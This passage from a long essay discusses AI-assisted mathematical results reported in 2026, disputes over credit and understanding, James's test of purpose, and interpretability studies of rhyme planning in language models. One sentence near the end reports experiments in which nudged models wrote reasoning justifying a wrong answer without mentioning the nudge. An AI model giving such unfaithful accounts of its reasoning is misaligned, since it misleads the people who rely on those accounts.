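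According to Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, no human intervened once OpenAI had trained the model and given it the problem. People contributed the question, the theory of the number systems, and later improvements. For instance, Will Sawin built the steps from a single prime number, where the model had used many.

### Recombination, long search or new idea?

Each of the nine also wrote about what the model had done, and they don't quite agree. Thomas Bloom thinks people missed the construction because it was unlikely that a good mathematician would spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and also know the right part of number theory. Jacob Tsimerman had come close. He looked for a counterexample using number systems with a limited number of coordinates and considered letting that number grow, but found this "a very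 scary dynamic" that often fails.

Sawin explains why the route looked unpromising. The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick one richer number system and take points from larger and larger regions of it. This gives the bound Erdős already had, whichever system you pick, so nothing suggests that richer systems are worth the trouble. The model instead kept the region fixed and enlarged the system. In its chain of thought, the notes it produced while working, it wrote "Number fields deserve a closer look" (number fields are these richer systems). Arul Shankar reports that in these notes the model goes quickly through ideas from many areas, mostly in search of a counterexample, and becomes methodical once it reaches the crucial idea.

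Gowers suggests comparing such discoveries by the length, in bits, of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. Each bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a proof needs k bits, an expert without hints could try all 2^k possibilities and then spend some time t on the details, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. Ten bits mean about a thousand attempts, and forty about a trillion. "Look for a counterexample" answers one yes-or-no question, but Gowers would count it as more than one bit because hardly anyone expected it to help.

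He guesses that this proof needs a fairly short set of hints, since many of its ideas were already in print. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem, which brought surprising new tools into the subject, would have needed a much longer set. This measure doesn't sharply separate a long search from a new idea, because a long enough search can find any idea. But the number of possibilities doubles with every bit, so a solver that reaches a forty-bit idea has presumably used a better method than trying them all.

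The disproof therefore looks mainly like recombination, which the model reached through a search that people had either not started or given up. Enlarging the system inside a fixed region comes closest to a new idea. Similar moves were familiar elsewhere in number theory, but Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood is less impressed. She believes that the experts who studied the model's counterexample would have found one in about the same time if anybody had brought them together to look for it. Nobody had a reason to do so, and her point counts more against the difficulty of the idea than against its originality.

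Luck is a less likely explanation than it was in May. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access. The system explored for 15 rounds, carrying partial results and failed attempts from each round into the next, and produced a 22-page draft with the same central design. Its developers chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so we can't judge from this one success how the system would do on open problems.

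The disproof also bears on Franceschelli and Musolesi's claim that language models cannot make transformational discoveries. It refutes the claim if that means a model will keep to the approaches people favour, since people had mostly tried to prove the conjecture. It does not refute the claim if that means a model cannot invent a new body of theory, because every concept in the disproof already existed.

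### A map that cannot be undone

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about when a calculation can be reversed. The squaring rule x² cannot be reversed, because 3 and −3 both give 9. Its slope, 2x, is zero at x = 0, where the curve turns back. A polynomial whose slope is the same everywhere and not zero, such as 3x + 2, can always be reversed. With several variables, the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope. It measures how much the rule stretches or squashes volumes near each point. The conjecture was that a polynomial rule can be reversed if this determinant is the same everywhere and not zero.

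On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a rule in three variables for which this is false. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives it in full. From x, y and z it calculates three new numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output alone doesn't determine the input. Anyone can check this by hand. For the second input, for example, the last line is 2 + 4½ − 6½ = 0. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

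According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The paper also confirmed the result with another proof checker. The personal blog post *the tool is not the author* gives the model a smaller role, saying that Alpöge steered and the model let him check far more candidates than he could have by hand.

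Tao's arithmetic makes that hard to accept as a full explanation. The map consists of three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, each with up to 120 coefficients, so there are at most 360 numbers to choose. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 other coefficients apparently have to vanish. Checking random candidates would almost certainly find nothing. Somebody or something must have restricted the search to a very special family, and that restriction was probably the creative part. The finished formula doesn't show whether the restriction came from Alpöge or from Fable.

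### Fluids and primes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and whether their solutions can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A simpler equation shows this kind of breakdown. If a speed starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, it reaches 1/(1 − t) after t seconds. The speed is 10 after 0.9 seconds and 100 after 0.99, and it has no finite value at 1 second. Mathematicians call this *blowup*. In a fluid, friction works against such growth, but it was unclear whether friction would always prevent blowup.

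On 8 September OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that a fluid can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The day before, Tristan Buckmaster had announced a similar result, found with Alpöge, for the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of misconduct; according to Live Science, he says the company took up the method after hearing about the pair's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, adds that Buckmaster gave much of the credit for his construction to ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI to prove the stronger result that blowup can happen without an outside force.

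Also in November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,627, an error of about 130. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. The square root of a million is 1,000.

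Alpöge posted a four-page explanation and a 17-million-line proof in Lean, which the Lean community certified the next day. Pagel says such systems draw on published mathematics, propose a strategy, break it into smaller claims and work on many of these in parallel, while some agents supervise others and abandon dead ends. Alpöge guided the approach but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

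In August, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) observed that AI had settled nearly all of its famous problems by finding counterexamples. When he first heard about the unit distance result in May, he mistook it for a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a machine stumbling on a counterexample without deep insight. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis undermined that reassurance, because a machine helped to prove it. No human has read the whole proof, however, so it is unclear whether it contains the kind of major new idea Gowers had in mind.

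### Is an answer enough?

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration against how AI companies were using mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. Famous problems used to be good landmarks because solving one was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually teach. The medallists fear that machines will produce true-or-false answers faster than anyone can absorb them, and that companies rushing to announce results will fail to credit earlier work.

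The complaint is similar to the one about specification gaming, and the four results support it to different degrees. Bloom asked whether the unit distance disproof had taught mathematicians anything about the problem, and his answer was a moderate yes. He thought it showed that number theory is more relevant to such questions than they had suspected, but that it provided no powerful new geometric tools. The Riemann proof has taught them much less so far.

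Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) argues that some mathematicians seek understanding so that they can solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand, and that neither temperament is wrong. M. Levent Doğan adds in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that universities and journals rewarded published results for decades, so it is odd to blame machines for being good at producing them. Both replies show that mathematicians have had goals other than the medallists', but not that answers without understanding would be good for the subject.

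In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász argues that getting answers matters more than what researchers learn by finding them. If AI could find a cure for cancer in weeks, he says, nobody would accept researchers insisting on the slow route because they learn more from it. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, replies in effect that mathematics cannot separate answers from understanding, because people who lack understanding can't work out which answers they need. Their positions are close, since Juhász assumes that the machine supplies a proof people can read. But even an answer without a readable proof has some value. Mathematicians spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and knowing that it is true would be enough to remove the "if" from all of them.

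The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than the medallists. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be intelligible to people, shareable among them and a source of insight. They say a proof is special because in principle you can go through it yourself, without taking anybody's word for it. Nobody can go through 17 million lines, and by Alpöge's own estimate a readable version would run to more than 250,000 pages.

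Their argument does not apply to the unit distance disproof, which in its shortened form takes a few pages and requires a graduate course or two. The Jacobian counterexample is an awkward case for them. Anyone can check it in full without trusting anyone else, but the check gives no hint of why the formula works. Tao wrote that in this form it looks like a "massive miracle", and that a geometric explanation came later. So a reader can check a proof, even one that fits in a paragraph, without gaining insight from it.

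In the other response to the medallists, Timothy Nguyen points to human proofs with the same fault. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Readability can also improve. Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a version of 76,000 lines appeared five days after the Riemann announcement. If a proof had to provide insight, the same file could fail to be a proof in November and become one the following year, when somebody understood it. It seems more natural to say that the hypothesis was proved in November and that the understanding is still to come.

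De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing if read as describing what mathematicians want from a proof. In Fortune (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that understanding a result means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. This is close to Gowers's short list of hints. Until someone extracts such a list from the Riemann proof, nobody can say how original its ideas are.

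### Method, answer and credit

Arguments about these results often run together whether the method was creative, whether the answer was valuable and who deserves the credit.

| Result | Was the method creative? | What is the answer worth? | Who has a claim to credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | A new use of known theory | Refutes an 80-year-old belief | The model, and the number theorists it drew on |
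| Jacobian | Very probably, since blind search would have failed | Ends the search for a proof in three or more variables | Mathew, Alpöge and Fable |
| Forced blowup | Depends on how much came from earlier work | Settles a Millennium problem | Disputed |
| Riemann hypothesis | Unclear until people have read the proof | Removes the "if" from many theorems | Alpöge and Claude |

If credit went to whoever chose the problem, as some people would have it, Erdős would get the credit for the unit distance disproof, a result he thought was false. He offered $500 for a proof or disproof, which suggests that he expected the credit for solving the problem to go to someone else. Nobody at OpenAI needed great insight to pick the problem either, since it was one of the best-known open questions in geometry. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, reports in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that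 AI models can now solve some hard problems from a single prompt that names the problem, perhaps suggests earlier work to build on, and tells the model not to give up.

Guiding the AI is a better reason for giving people credit. Alpöge guided Claude through much of the Riemann proof, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the strategy was his. No one guided the AI in the unit distance case, so no one earns credit for it on that basis.

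It is harder to settle how much the model took from earlier authors. Alon and colleagues trace the central ideas of the disproof to several groups of mathematicians, and Wood complains that the model's paper did not cite closely related work. If a person had left out those references, readers would assume that the person had reached the ideas without seeing that work, but they can't assume this about a model trained on nearly everything in print. This also affects whether the result counts as creative, because an idea taken from the training data is not new even to the model. Guillen concludes more cheerfully that mathematicians can take communal pride in such results, because the machine builds on what all of them wrote.

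The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, calls for authorship to remain human. Anthropic lists Claude as an author and OpenAI signs papers as a company, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Authorship rules also have to settle who is responsible for mistakes, so mathematicians could reasonably refuse to list machines as authors and still call the machines' methods creative.

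### What choosing a problem would look like

People who locate creativity in problem finding can accept all four results without changing their minds. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, says that human mathematicians follow their curiosity to a few questions and try to understand them deeply, whereas the best independent work by AI has come from going through whole lists of problems that people wrote. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) quotes a report in which Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects human expertise to remain essential for identifying promising questions. Gowers doubts that this will last, and guessed in May that AI would soon reach a high level at asking interesting questions and building theories.

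Attempts at machine mathematics, including Lenat's AM, began long before language models. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti proposed conjectures about networks of linked points. It looked for inequalities that held for every network in its collection and discarded those that added no new information. One conjecture was that the average number of links on the shortest path between two points in a connected network is never more than the largest number of points you can pick with no direct link between any of them. For four points in a row, the average is 10/6, or about 1.67, and you can pick two. The mathematician Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

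A machine has produced questions that good mathematicians thought worth answering. But Fajtlowicz wrote the rules that decided which inequalities to keep, just as Lenat wrote AM's scoring rules, so part of the taste was theirs. Today's systems make many choices within a problem, such as which line of attack to pursue in the next round, but people still choose the problem.

A convincing test would have to separate choosing questions from producing them, since any program can turn out thousands by changing a number in an old conjecture. Researchers could give a system an area of mathematics and allow it only ten questions. They would check that none was already in print, mix them with questions from mathematicians and trivial variations on known problems, and ask experts who did not know the sources which ones they would spend a year on. The experts' choices would be early evidence, and better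 evidence would come years later if the machine's questions had led to results that people used in other work.

A critic could say that people who ask a system to find good mathematical questions have still set its objective, as they would by asking it to invent a game as good as Go. But PhD supervisors set students much the same task, and nobody concludes that the supervisors found the questions. It would be even harder to dismiss a system that was told to settle one conjecture and came back with a different question that mathematicians agreed was better.

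## Fixed ends and varying means as a mark of mind

An AI system that tries one approach after another until it settles a given conjecture has a fixed end and varying means. William James thought we recognise a mind by this pattern. He was writing about animals and people, and no machine of his day behaved this way, so he did not have to decide what to say about one that did.

### Romeo, the filings and the frog

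*The Principles of Psychology* (James, 1918; first published in 1890) compares iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever because nothing moves them round its edge. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly while the way is clear. If somebody builds a wall between them, he climbs over it or finds some other way to reach her instead of standing with his face against it.

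James's other comparison is between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising from the bottom of a pail are trapped if a jar of water is held upside down over them, although a short dip towards the rim would free them. A frog in the same place also swims straight up, because it needs air, but when it meets the glass it explores, swims back down and comes out under the rim.

Romeo and the frog have a fixed end and can change their path to it indefinitely, whereas the filings have a fixed path and reach the magnet only by accident of what lies in the way. James concluded that pursuing future ends and choosing means to them are "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality in a phenomenon". He also claimed that an intelligent agent's idea of an end it has not yet reached helps to determine what it does. Bubbles usually reach the surface too, but they don't rise because of any idea of the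 surface.

Physiologists had already applied this sort of test in the laboratory. When they put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, its right foot wiped the acid off. When they then cut off that foot, the frog often wiped with its left foot instead. Pflüger and Lewes took this as evidence that the frog's leg had moved for a purpose. They reasoned that if the acid merely set off the right leg, as a trigger fires its own barrel of a shotgun, the stump would wave in the air, which does sometimes happen, and the left foot would not take over. Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres could often still escape from under the glass.

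James used these arguments to show how people apply the test, and declined to say whether they were sound. He warned that an action can be useful to an animal without the animal doing it for the sake of the result. Most people attribute plant growth and digestion to blind mechanism. He also admitted that an outside observer might be unable to tell automatic acts from willed ones. Shutting your eye against a cinder, throwing out your hands as you fall and running for a train are all suitable means to an end, but only the last is fully voluntary.

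The frog's change of foot is weaker evidence of mind than it looks, because two rules would produce it: wipe with the foot on the same side, and if the stinging continues, wipe with the other. A machine with those rules could change its means only once, whereas Romeo could borrow a ladder, bribe a servant or send a letter. The test is more demanding if we ask how many different obstacles a creature can get round, particularly ones it was not designed to handle.

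### Purpose as feedback

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early text of the field that Wiener later named cybernetics. They explained purpose, in animals and machines alike, by negative feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from its goal and acts to reduce the difference. They counted a torpedo that homes in on its target as purposeful, but not a clock.

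Suppose a torpedo is pointing 8 degrees away from a ship, and each correction removes a fraction k of the error:

new error = (1 − k) × old error.

If k is ½, the error shrinks from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. If k is 2½, the torpedo overcorrects and the error grows with each swing, from 8 to −12, 18 and −27. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow compared a machine that overcorrects in this way to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more as they lift a glass of water to their mouths. The comparison supports their account by showing that it can explain how purposeful movements fail as well as how they succeed.

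Feedback also counters the argument of Liebmann, whom James cited, that clockwork cannot notice that it is running slow and try to correct itself. A modern clock that receives a time signal by radio corrects itself regularly, and nobody thinks this gives it a conscience.

But feedback alone is not enough to pass James's test. A homing torpedo behind a sea wall would get stuck like the filings, because any turn that could take it round the wall would increase its error, and it would steer back. The simulated robots that Lehman and Stanley rewarded for closeness to the goal got stuck in dead ends for the same reason. To get round an obstacle, a system has to move away from its goal for a while. It can do this by wandering until something works, as James's frog seems to, or by planning a route.

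### Beliefs for thermostats

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) was willing to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat. In his account, it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its goal is for the room to be OK. It has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heating is on. McCarthy admitted that he said this "partly as a provocation", and that one can understand a thermostat perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to it.

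He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He also preferred to ascribe only as many beliefs as were needed to explain the behaviour, so he would ascribe none to a stone.

The upstairs of McCarthy's house was once too hot because a valve had stuck when a controller tried to shut off the hot water. While looking for the fault, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was the cause, but talking about beliefs helped him to list the possible faults. His household then turned off the whole system, let the house cool and allowed both floors to warm up together. McCarthy pointed out that the heating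 system was physically capable of doing this, but could not detect that its command had failed. By his standards the thermostat had a goal and three possible beliefs, but only the people found another way to reach the goal when the usual means failed.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining things the *intentional stance*. Someone who takes this stance towards a system treats it as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Pearson and colleagues explain that, on Dennett's view, we do the same with other people, whose mental states we cannot see either. In both cases, successful predictions justify ascribing the beliefs and desires.

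McCarthy argued that even somebody who knew exactly how a machine worked could still need the intentional stance. His example was robots living in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. These robots could know all the laws of their world and exactly how it began. But they are made of the same cells, and any simulation they ran would be slower than the world itself, so they could never catch up with the present. McCarthy claimed, without proof, that they would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to one another to compete or cooperate.

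The stance is more useful for some systems than for others. Saying that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees adds almost nothing to saying that it switches on at 19 and off at 21, but assuming that Deep Blue wanted to keep its queen was a far quicker way to predict its moves than following its search. But then whether we ascribe wants to a system depends partly on our own limits. An engineer with a fast enough computer could predict Deep Blue's moves without mentioning wants, even though Deep Blue itself would be the same. A defender of Dennett can reply that the pattern in its moves is real even if nobody needs it to make predictions. That seems right, but a real pattern in a system's behavior could have many different causes inside the system.

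### Does a route planner pass?

Suppose you are driving to a theatre across a river, seven minutes away by the nearest bridge. The bridge closes, and the route planner on your phone sends you six minutes in the opposite direction to another bridge, so that you arrive after 19 minutes. A standard method for finding the quickest route is:

1. Mark the starting point as zero minutes away.
2. Of the junctions not yet settled, take the one with the shortest time so far and settle it.
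3. For each road leaving that junction, work out the time to the other end, and keep it if it is the best so far.
4. Repeat until the destination is settled, then trace the route back to the start.

When the bridge closes, the planner drops that road from its list and searches again. It keeps the same end but changes the means, taking a detour that the torpedo could not. It also seems to meet James's requirement about the idea of the end. The planner stores the destination before you get there, and the destination helps determine your first turn. If you had entered the station instead, you might have turned left.

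One response is to grant that the planner has a very small mind, which believes that the bridge is closed. McCarthy could accept this, because he ascribed mental qualities one at a time and did not think that having one meant having the rest. The other response is to say that passing the test does not prove that something has a mind.

Giving the test less weight seems more reasonable. In 1890 the things that found their way round unexpected obstacles were animals, which also share traits such as nervous systems, needs and probably feelings. Getting round obstacles was therefore a good sign of those other traits. The planner gets round obstacles but lacks most of those traits, so the ability is now weaker evidence of them. James could have accepted this, since he used the criterion to decide what to include in his book and thought the boundary of the mental was vague.

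The planner also passes only within narrow limits, because its only means are the roads on its map. If a flood has destroyed a bridge that the map still shows, the planner keeps directing you back to it, much as the filings keep pressing against the card, while you can park and walk across a footbridge. The AI agent that had to speed up a slow program has far more means available, since it can change any part of the code. Descartes had already singled out breadth as what machines would lack. Someone who dismisses the planner because its means are so limited has less reason to dismiss the agent.

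Evolution raises a different problem, because it varies the means without any idea of the end. The program that evolved Thompson's circuit scored each candidate but had no representation of the circuit it was heading for. James made the same point about Darwin's theory in 1879, writing that natural selection brings about survival but cannot intend it. We therefore cannot tell from a system's behavior whether the idea of an end helped to cause that behavior, and would have to examine the system's internal workings to find out.

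### Finding the rhyme before the line

Researchers can do this with language models, and rhyming verse is a convenient test. A model writes a line piece by piece, so it could improvise and look for a rhyme at the end, or choose the last word first and write towards it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then worked backwards from the last word:

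1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations with 30 million *features*. These are units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to something recognisable, such as the word "rabbit".
2. They traced which features had contributed to the choice of "rabbit".
3. They found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.
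4. They went back to the original model, weakened or strengthened those features, and looked at what it wrote.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, they could make the line end with that word instead, but only if they added it at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, a couplet that began with clouds and falling rain continued "And all the world is wet and green."

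This comes close to what James required. Features in the model represented a word before the model wrote it and helped determine the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features made the word "like" more probable, which set up the comparison with a rabbit. The experiment with "habit" resembles the one with the frog's foot, because when Lindsey and colleagues blocked one way of completing the rhyme, the model used another. But "habit" was already active as an alternative, so the switch is no better evidence of resourcefulness than the frog's use of its other foot.

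Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. They also say their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. The study is therefore strong evidence that this model sometimes plans a rhyme, but a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

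### A plan has to do something

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download. A word that an experimenter can read from a model's internal activity may play no part in what the model writes, so they tested both whether the coming rhyme word could be read and whether it affected the output. They trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyme word from a model's activity at the line break, and these worked better on larger models. Then they replaced that activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion adjustable numbers, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63 per cent of samples, though with only five pairs of poems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 78 per cent. In the other models, including one with 70 billion, the replacement had almost no effect, and the models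 kept drawing on the last word of the first line.

Jacopin (2026) tested small models in *Planning or Improvisation?*, and they did no better. When Jacopin injected a word at the line break, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. Replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without any intervention. Jacopin does not think this refutes the Claude result, because these models are far smaller and the method for finding features was different.

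An end that guides a line should also affect the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if the end has this effect. Their simplest example is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family, the smallest models always wrote "a", and only the model with 14 billion parameters reliably wrote "an". Features for "accountant" were active in that model before it wrote the article, and when Hanna and Ameisen switched them off, it got "an" wrong more often.

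The results for couplets were less impressive. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had. These models usually started the line with little planning and referred back to earlier text for the rhyme near the end of the line.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from 23 models, including some from the same Qwen family. They measured the average difference in a model's activity between lines ending in words like "sick" and lines ending in words like "pain", then added that difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme in every model. It also changed earlier words in the second line, so that "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring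 above bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete the second line. The models' completions rhymed as intended more often than chance, so the earlier words must have been leading up to that rhyme.

Maar and colleagues compared their models with chance, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a redirected line led up to the new rhyme better than the original line did. A model with only a weak tendency to plan could pass the first test and fail the second. Maar and colleagues also usually had to intervene on the last word of the first line, which could change the target sound without affecting any plan for a particular word. The safest reading is that the required sound influences the line to some extent in many models, and that at least a few choose a likely last word before they begin the line.

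More recent models may plan more. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 plans in advance to end a couplet with "rabbit". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which one network puts a model's internal activity into words and another reconstructs the activity from those words. These descriptions are much easier to read than millions of features, but showing that the model uses a described plan still requires an intervention.

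### Can AI represent what it is about to make?

Pearson and colleagues write that AI systems appear unable to represent their target outputs, "even approximately", or to desire them before producing them. They support this with a passage from 2020, when nobody had done these experiments. The evidence from Claude counts against the claim about representing. A single word is far less than a whole poem, but even an approximate representation of the output would count against the claim. The feature for "rabbit" stands for the word and helps produce it, so denying that it is a *mental* representation needs a separate argument.

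AI agents also plan over much longer stretches by writing their plans down. A written plan represents something the agent has not done yet, though it may not guide the agent's work. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models then wrote reasoning that justified it. An answer the models had not yet given was shaping the steps that supposedly led to it, and they did not mention this in their written reasoning.

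None of this shows that a model desires anything. Pearson and colleagues can keep their main argument, since they treat intentions as only one sign of creative ability. A model that plans its rhymes would show one more of these signs.

### Goals without consciousness

A representation that steers a system towards an end is evidence of a goal. Claiming that the system is conscious of the goal, or that reaching it matters to the system, is a much bigger step. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Das, 2023) separates the functional side of agency, what a system does, from the phenomenal side, what it feels like. The rhyme experiments concern the functional side. They can show that "rabbit" came first and affected what followed, but their results would be the same whether or not looking for a rhyme felt like anything to the system.

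In an earlier article, *Are We Automata?* (1879), James had tied goals more closely to consciousness, arguing that words such as "use" and "good" do not apply in a world without it. It makes no difference to the atoms in a body whether they make up a living animal or a dead one. A result is better only if somebody compares the possibilities and prefers it. On this view, the theatre is a goal because you want to go there, while the planner only has a location stored in its memory.

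James said only that the consciousness that sets the standard must be *someone's*. It need not belong to the thing that meets the standard, and could be a driver's or a programmer's. If he was right, finding a goal in a machine is evidence that somebody cares about the result, and with a fixed objective we usually know who that is. He also knew that people can pursue ends without attending to them, as when a practised pianist plays or someone buttons a coat while thinking about something else.

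James's contemporaries could not settle the matter from behaviour either. Thomas Huxley started from the headless frog, which acts sensibly and probably feels nothing, and concluded that feelings do not cause human behaviour. Lewes reasoned the other way, from human beings, whose feelings seem to guide them, to the conclusion that the frog's spinal cord must feel something. James said these arguments could "mutually eat each other up to all eternity". Anyone who argues from the route planner that Claude can plan a rhyme without feeling anything, or from human poets that Claude must feel something, is repeating one of them.

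## Generality and inner process: what more a mind might need

Huxley and Lewes drew opposite conclusions from behaviour that a headless frog shares with a person. In 1637 René Descartes had looked instead for things that any person can do and no machine could, and proposed two tests for telling people from machines built to resemble them.

Descartes thought a machine could be told from a person by its conversation and by the range of things it could do. He could imagine a machine that produced words when something acted on its organs, but not one that arranged them to suit whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. A machine might also do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others and so reveal that it did not act from knowledge. *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge* quotes his explanation that reason is "an universal instrument", available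 on every occasion, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought no machine could contain enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in a life.

That explanation no longer holds up. In the 1930s Turing described a single machine that could do any calculation a special-purpose machine could do, if given the steps. Its parts stay the same and only the contents of its memory change, so the number of parts doesn't limit the number of things it can do. Descartes could still have been right that machines would be narrow, but he would need another reason.

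### Prompted but not compelled

Chatbots now reply sensibly to nearly anything people type, so they seem to pass the conversation test as Descartes wrote it. Carchidi (2026), in *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, argues that they fail the test Descartes intended. He distinguishes productivity, the ability to build new structures out of given elements, from creativity, which he takes to be using that ability in ways that suit a situation but are not caused by it. He follows the linguist Noam Chomsky, who holds that circumstances may incline people to speak but do not compel them, whereas a machine can only be compelled.

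Chomsky argued in 1959 against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as a response to stimuli. Someone watching the rain might remark that the garden needed it, or that they left a window open, or say nothing. Skinner could name the stimulus only after hearing the remark, so his explanation predicted nothing. Carchidi thinks language models are different because their output reliably starts when an input arrives, whatever the input is about. He thinks the same of agents, which work on goals users give them. Agents founded a religion on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, but people had registered and directed them, and a timed signal prompted them to post. Adding randomness wouldn't free them either, since a random remark is unlikely to be appropriate.

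This comparison applies different standards to people and machines. We can predict *that* a model will answer, but Skinner's trouble was predicting *what* a person would say, and nobody can predict the wording of a model's reply without running the model. People also answer predictably when a stranger asks them the time. The remaining difference is that a person can start talking unprompted, while an ordinary chatbot does nothing between prompts. Engineers could change that by running a model continuously on its own output and camera images. Carchidi would say that those inputs compel it, but our eyes and ears constantly supply inputs too, and he allows that science might one day explain ordinary speech.

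Carchidi applies his view to the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and says the model would be unfree even if it knew that the disproof was correct. That concession seems important, because a system that knew its proof was correct would have at least one mental state, whether or not it could have done otherwise. His condition is for free will, and many people who doubt that humans have free will are sure that humans have minds.

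### Ravens, a crow and AlphaGo

Psychologists who study animals have tests of generality that don't depend on language. In one, a raven sits on a perch with food hanging below it on a string. The string is too long for one pull to bring up the food, so the bird has to pull, hold the slack under its foot and pull again. One raven in Bernd Heinrich's experiments, which had never done this before, pecked at the string a few times, then repeated a sequence of six actions at least five times without a mistake until it had the food.

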